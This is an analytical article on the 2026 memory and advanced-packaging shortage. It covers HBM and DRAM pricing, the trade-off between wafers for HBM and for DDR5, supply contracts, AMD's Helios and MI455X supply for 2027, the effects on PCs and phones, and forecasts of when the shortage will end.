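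But even the modest growth that AMD forecasts would require customers to spend about $2.1 trillion on data centers in 2030 alone, if accelerators and systems still made up two-thirds of a data center's cost, as Huang's figures suggest. If the market in 2030 turned out to be half what AMD forecasts, it would be about $700 billion, slightly less than Nvidia's and AMD's expected combined sales in 2027. The fabs that Samsung and its competitors plan to open from 2028 would then be supplying a market that had stopped growing.

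## Whether money can buy scarce memory and packaging

Buyers as a group spent nearly $200 billion on DRAM in the third quarter of 2026, 369% more than a year earlier, but got only about 4% more memory, according to Counterpoint estimates in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. By these estimates, the average price rose to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04), partly because of a shift toward expensive types such as HBM.

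All four views depend on how long the shortage of memory and packaging lasts. Without parts, AMD can't profit from demand for inference, and Nvidia's reserved supply protects it less once parts are plentiful. Samsung's profits depend on high memory prices, and a sudden end to the shortage would support the view that the industry is overspending.

### Prices, lead times and new capacity

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). A 36-gigabyte stack holds 288 gigabits, so it would cost roughly $860 to $1,580, and the twelve stacks in an MI455X would cost roughly $10,400 to $19,000. Samsung can convert more of its existing lines to HBM, but its next big memory fab, P5, is not expected to open until 2028.

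The same three companies make most ordinary DRAM, along with CXMT and some smaller Taiwanese firms. *Memory suppliers lock down buyers as contract prices continue surging in 2H26* (Han, 2026) reports that by the end of June, the shortage had spread from HBM and other premium DRAM to almost every type of memory. TrendForce expects fourth-quarter contract prices to rise by another 10–15% for ordinary DRAM and 15–20% for NAND flash, the memory that stores files, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

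Antonio Neri, chief executive of the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, said some memory components took more than 40 weeks to arrive, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Projects 2027 Server Revenue Doubling as Memory Could Limit Growth* (2026). CXMT could add a lot of ordinary memory within two years, but not the HBM4 that AMD and Nvidia need.

TSMC makes most leading-edge wafers and probably charges about $30,000 for a 2-nanometer one. The MI455X needs both 2-nanometer and 3-nanometer wafers, and an analyst on AMD's August call said the 3-nanometer ones were in short supply. Su replied that adding capacity on a new process was always difficult, but that AMD needed fewer of the newest wafers because it built its processors from several dies. Samsung's Taylor fab should add 2-nanometer capacity in 2027, though AMD has announced no order there.

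For advanced packaging, AMD relies on TSMC's CoWoS-L technology for the MI455X and on ASE, SPIL and PTI for other products. Large makers of substrates include Ibiden in Japan and Unimicron in Taiwan. Companies mostly negotiate packaging and substrate prices in private, so the shortage is harder to measure than the one in memory. In November, 东方财富网 still listed packaging and substrates, along with wafers and HBM, as limits on AMD's growth.

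AMD's server CPUs give some idea of how quickly money can increase supply. Su said in August that CPU supply had been tight throughout the first half of the year because nobody had forecast much of the demand from AI agents. AMD had plenty of cash but still couldn't get enough CPUs immediately. It told analysts that it had spent "the past couple of quarters" arranging more wafers, packaging and substrates. In the third quarter, server sales more than doubled from a year earlier, well above the 80% growth AMD had forecast. Higher prices contributed, but AMD evidently obtained many more CPUs within about nine months. But CPUs don't contain HBM, so this is weaker evidence about the supply of accelerators.

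### How HBM reduces the supply of ordinary memory

HBM and ordinary DRAM use the same kind of wafer and often the same production lines, but a wafer yields far fewer gigabytes of HBM. Each HBM die needs room for thousands of vertical connections and a much wider interface, so fewer dies fit on a wafer. Stacking causes further losses because a single bad die or joint can ruin a stack. If each die in a twelve-die stack has a 99% chance of surviving assembly, only about 89% of stacks will work.

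Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E took about three times as many wafers as DDR5 to produce the same number of bits on the same process. It has since said that the ratio rises with each generation, so the ratio for HBM4 is probably higher than three to one.

Suppose a wafer yields 2,000 gigabytes of DDR5, and a memory maker moves 10,000 wafers a month to HBM.

- **Ordinary memory lost:** 10,000 × 2,000 = 20 million gigabytes, enough for 1.25 million laptops with 16 gigabytes each.
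- **HBM gained:** 20 million ÷ 3 = 6.7 million gigabytes, enough for about 15,400 MI455X accelerators, or 214 Helios racks.
- **Total memory output:** down by 13.3 million gigabytes a month.

At a ratio of four to one, the same wafers would supply only 161 racks. The amount of ordinary memory given up for each rack doesn't depend on the assumed yield of 2,000 gigabytes. At three to one, the wafers used for the 31,104 gigabytes of HBM in a Helios rack could have produced 93,312 gigabytes of DDR5, enough for 5,832 laptops, though in practice much of it would have gone into servers.

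High prices for ordinary memory also make HBM harder to get. If a wafer yields a third as many gigabits of HBM as of ordinary DRAM, HBM has to sell for three times as much per gigabit to bring in the same revenue. At TrendForce's 2027 prices for HBM4, a memory maker would bring in more revenue per wafer from ordinary DRAM once 16 gigabytes sold for more than about $128 to $235. The real threshold is lower because stacking adds to the cost of HBM. AMD and Nvidia are therefore competing for wafers with companies that buy memory for ordinary servers.

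According to TrendForce research reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026), cloud companies ordered more server DRAM as CPU supply improved, because AI agents also run on ordinary servers. Memory makers were moving their most advanced production toward servers but still couldn't supply the mix of products customers wanted, partly because packaging and testing capacity was short.

### Why a late buyer can't simply outbid the others

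Suppliers have already promised much of their future output to customers under multi-year contracts, such as Samsung's with five data-center companies. If memory makers produce 100 units a year and have promised 70, for example, signing contracts for another 15 reduces the amount left for other buyers from 30 units to 15, even though total output stays the same.

This may explain why industry sources in October expected DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters, as reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026). A cut in total output of that size is hard to believe when prices are this high and factories are full, so the figure more likely describes what buyers without long-term contracts can get. A month earlier, *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026), which featured the head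 of Team Group, a memory module maker, had linked new long-term agreements to a worsening imbalance in 2027.

Some contracts keep the price within a set range. In the fourth quarter, these ranges kept some server-memory sellers' price increases below the market average, 蘇 reports. Such a seller could earn more by diverting memory to a late buyer who offers the market price. But it would have to break its promise to a customer it expects to serve for years, including in the next downturn, when the late buyer may no longer be buying.

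Paying in advance doesn't shorten the years needed to build a clean room, and memory makers as profitable as Samsung don't need the cash. They may want something else from a customer, such as the foundry orders that Samsung sought from AMD.

Qualification causes another delay. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron follow the same HBM4 standard, but their stacks differ in heat, speed and the design of the base die. A stack that has passed Nvidia's tests for Rubin still has to pass AMD's tests with the MI455X. AMD can't skip this step, because a faulty stack can ruin the whole package. Custom HBM would be even harder to resell.

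Even qualified memory is useless without the other parts. The number of accelerators AMD can build in a month is:

accelerators = the smallest of (sets of processor dies, HBM stacks ÷ 12, packaging slots, substrates)

Suppose AMD has enough dies and substrates for 12,000 accelerators, enough packaging capacity for 11,000, and 120,000 HBM stacks. At 12 stacks per accelerator, it can build 10,000. If it buys another 24,000 stacks, enough for 2,000 more accelerators, it can build only 1,000 more because packaging becomes the limit. The other 12,000 stacks, worth at least $10 million at TrendForce's prices, go into storage.

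Over a longer period, money does move memory from one industry to another. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and NAND will account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It projects that their total capital spending will grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. Memory makers have responded by shifting capacity from PCs and phones to servers.

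The 68% figure looks too high, though. If total spending grew by 50% and memory's share rose to 68%, cloud companies would spend 2.2 times as much on memory in 2027 and about 9% less on everything else. That doesn't fit Nvidia's forecast of 75% growth, even if TrendForce counts the HBM inside accelerators as memory. Nvidia would have to get nearly all its growth from other customers.

### AMD's supply for 2027

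AMD claimed less about its supply in August than some reports suggested. Morgan wrote that the company had enough wafers, substrates, interposers (the layers that connect dies inside a package) and HBM to meet its commitments, with a little to spare. Su told analysts that AMD had "supply to more than meet the guidance". On memory, she said there was "very good visibility into HBM allocation" for what AMD expected to deliver in 2027. An allocation is a share of a supplier's planned output, so it can shrink if the supplier has production problems. Su didn't say whether AMD had a binding contract for its full allocation.

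Two months later, Su was in South Korea to secure more HBM, Tom's Hardware reported. In November, AMD's management acknowledged that demand exceeded supply, according to 东方财富网. In Kovar's milder account, an analyst asked whether demand would exceed supply, and Su replied that AMD was working with its partners to get more parts and saw a good opportunity to do so.

These reports are consistent with the August statement, because AMD's plans had grown in the meantime. Its November forecast of doubled server revenue in 2027 is up to 18% above the August one, and it also expects more from accelerators. AMD said it had obtained more supply to support this growth. EconoTimes reports that at a conference around the start of December, AMD again said the availability of memory, substrates and packaging supported its 2027 forecast.

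These statements all come from AMD, which needs customers to believe that it can deliver. The $3 billion rise in AMD's inventory in the third quarter is somewhat better evidence, because it means AMD was receiving large amounts of parts or finished products. But it's unclear from the total how much of this was HBM, and AMD needs far more for 2027. AMD probably has enough supply to grow very fast, but not enough to meet all the demand it sees.

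### The price of Helios's extra memory

Helios carries 50% more HBM than Vera Rubin, as AMD (2026) advertised in slides for the July launch. The table shows what this memory would cost at TrendForce's 2027 prices. AMD and Nvidia keep their actual prices secret.

| HBM in one rack | Helios | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 31.1 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Cost at $3 per gigabit | $0.75 million | $0.50 million |
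| Cost at $5.50 per gigabit | $1.37 million | $0.91 million |
| Effect of a $1 rise per gigabit | $249,000 | $166,000 |

AMD also earns less revenue per rack than Nvidia to cover the cost of HBM. At 250 kilowatts per rack, a gigawatt of Helios would have 4,000 racks containing $3.0 billion to $5.5 billion of HBM. On the August call, Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya estimated AMD's revenue at $15 billion or more per gigawatt, while Su said only that it was in the "double-digit billions". At $15 billion, HBM would cost AMD 20–36% of its revenue. If Vera Rubin racks use the same power, HBM would cost Nvidia only 5–9% of the $40 billion it expects per gigawatt. A rise in HBM prices could therefore hurt AMD's profit margin about four times as much as Nvidia's, unless AMD raised its own prices.

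Dave Vellante of theCUBE Research told SiliconANGLE in August that Helios's heavy use of HBM, which is in limited supply, was reducing AMD's margins. The effect has been small so far. AMD expects its gross margin to fall by about one percentage point in the fourth quarter, and that drop may just reflect the larger share of accelerators in its sales.

The extra memory improves performance, but less than proportionally. In the earlier example of a 70-gigabyte model, an MI455X with full memory produced 22% fewer tokens per gigabyte of HBM than Rubin. A comparison with large, idle caches would be more favorable to AMD, but this one shows why some customers might prefer chips with less memory during a shortage.

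Su had already said in August that customers were looking for ways to use less memory, and that AMD could reduce the amount for workloads such as medium-sized models. In November, AMD added the MI450X, a version with less HBM. The memory for 72 MI455X accelerators is enough for 108 MI450Xs, so AMD can sell more accelerators from the same HBM allocation if it can also get the extra processor dies and packaging.

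GamesBeat (2026) reports that AMD has also bought MEXT, a start-up whose software helps servers make better use of their memory by predicting which data a program will need.

### PCs, phones and game consoles

AMD's gaming revenue fell 31% in the second quarter, to $779 million. AMD attributed most of the drop to lower sales of the custom processors it makes for game consoles, which are late in their product cycle. GamesBeat also points to the age of Sony's and Microsoft's consoles. Memory prices were a smaller factor and mattered more for graphics cards. Su said higher component costs had raised card prices and reduced demand, but AMD didn't publish separate figures for the two causes.

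AMD's gaming revenue fell 40% in the third quarter from a year earlier, according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026). But at $773 million, it was only 1% lower than in the second quarter. The year-on-year drop was larger than in the second quarter because sales had risen between the same two quarters of 2025. AMD had warned in August that gaming revenue would fall sharply from the second quarter, so gaming did better than the company expected.

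The effect on PCs is clearer. AMD expected sales of PC processors to grow slightly from the second quarter to the third, but they fell from $3.1 billion to $2.9 billion. Su said PC sales to final customers slowed late in the quarter because memory and other components had become more expensive, though other things affect PC sales too. AMD is planning for worldwide PC unit sales to fall by at least 10% in 2027.

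Prices will probably put more pressure on PC makers in the months ahead. TrendForce expected them to start using up their expensive memory in the fourth quarter, 蘇 reports. They kept buying despite the prices because they feared an even tighter supply in 2027. To save money, some were considering GDDR6, an older type of graphics memory, but suppliers are phasing it out.

Phone makers are already producing fewer phones as memory costs rise and their stocks of cheaper memory run out. Phone memory remains scarce despite this drop in demand because memory makers are moving production capacity to server memory.

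Samsung both makes memory and buys it for its phones. High memory prices have squeezed its phone division, and in the third quarter its businesses outside chips together earned only about 0.9 trillion won. That total includes displays, so if the display business earned more than 0.9 trillion won, the rest lost money overall. Memory prices can't explain the whole result, which also covers televisions and home appliances. When the phone division buys memory from Samsung's chip division, the higher price moves profit within the company, whereas phone makers without a memory business lose that money.

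### Forecasts of when the shortage will end

Forecasts range from the middle of 2027 to after 2030, partly because they measure different things.

| Who made the forecast | What they expect | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | DRAM prices stabilize around mid-2027 | Smaller price increases until then |
| TrendForce | Prices still rising by 0–5% a quarter in late 2027 | Cloud companies' spending grows another 50% in 2027 |
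| Neri of HPE | Shortages until at least the second half of 2028 | HPE's experience as a buyer, including waits of over 40 weeks |
| Morningstar | Memory cycle turns down in 2029 | Large additions to capacity in 2027 and 2028 |
| Some memory suppliers, according to AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster | Shortages through 2030 | Not published |

Prices can level off while memory is still scarce, if phone and PC makers have given up on buying more but cloud companies still can't get all they want. TrendForce expects increases of 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two. Based on these figures, reported in EconoTimes, prices would be 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. That is a much slower rise than in 2026, but buyers would get no relief from current prices.

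The forecast of shortages through 2030 deserves the most suspicion. Papermaster was only repeating what some suppliers had told AMD, and memory makers benefit when customers believe such forecasts, because worried customers sign longer contracts. Neri also has a motive to predict a long shortage, which helps HPE justify its price increases. But the waiting times he described are concrete, and his date fits the construction schedule for new factories, including Samsung's P5.

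The shortage could also end because demand weakens. If cloud companies stopped increasing their spending in 2027, memory could become plentiful before P5 opened. Customers who signed multi-year contracts at 2026 prices would then be paying more than companies that waited. AMD and Nvidia can't avoid this risk, because they have to reserve parts for 2028 before they know whether those parts will still be scarce.
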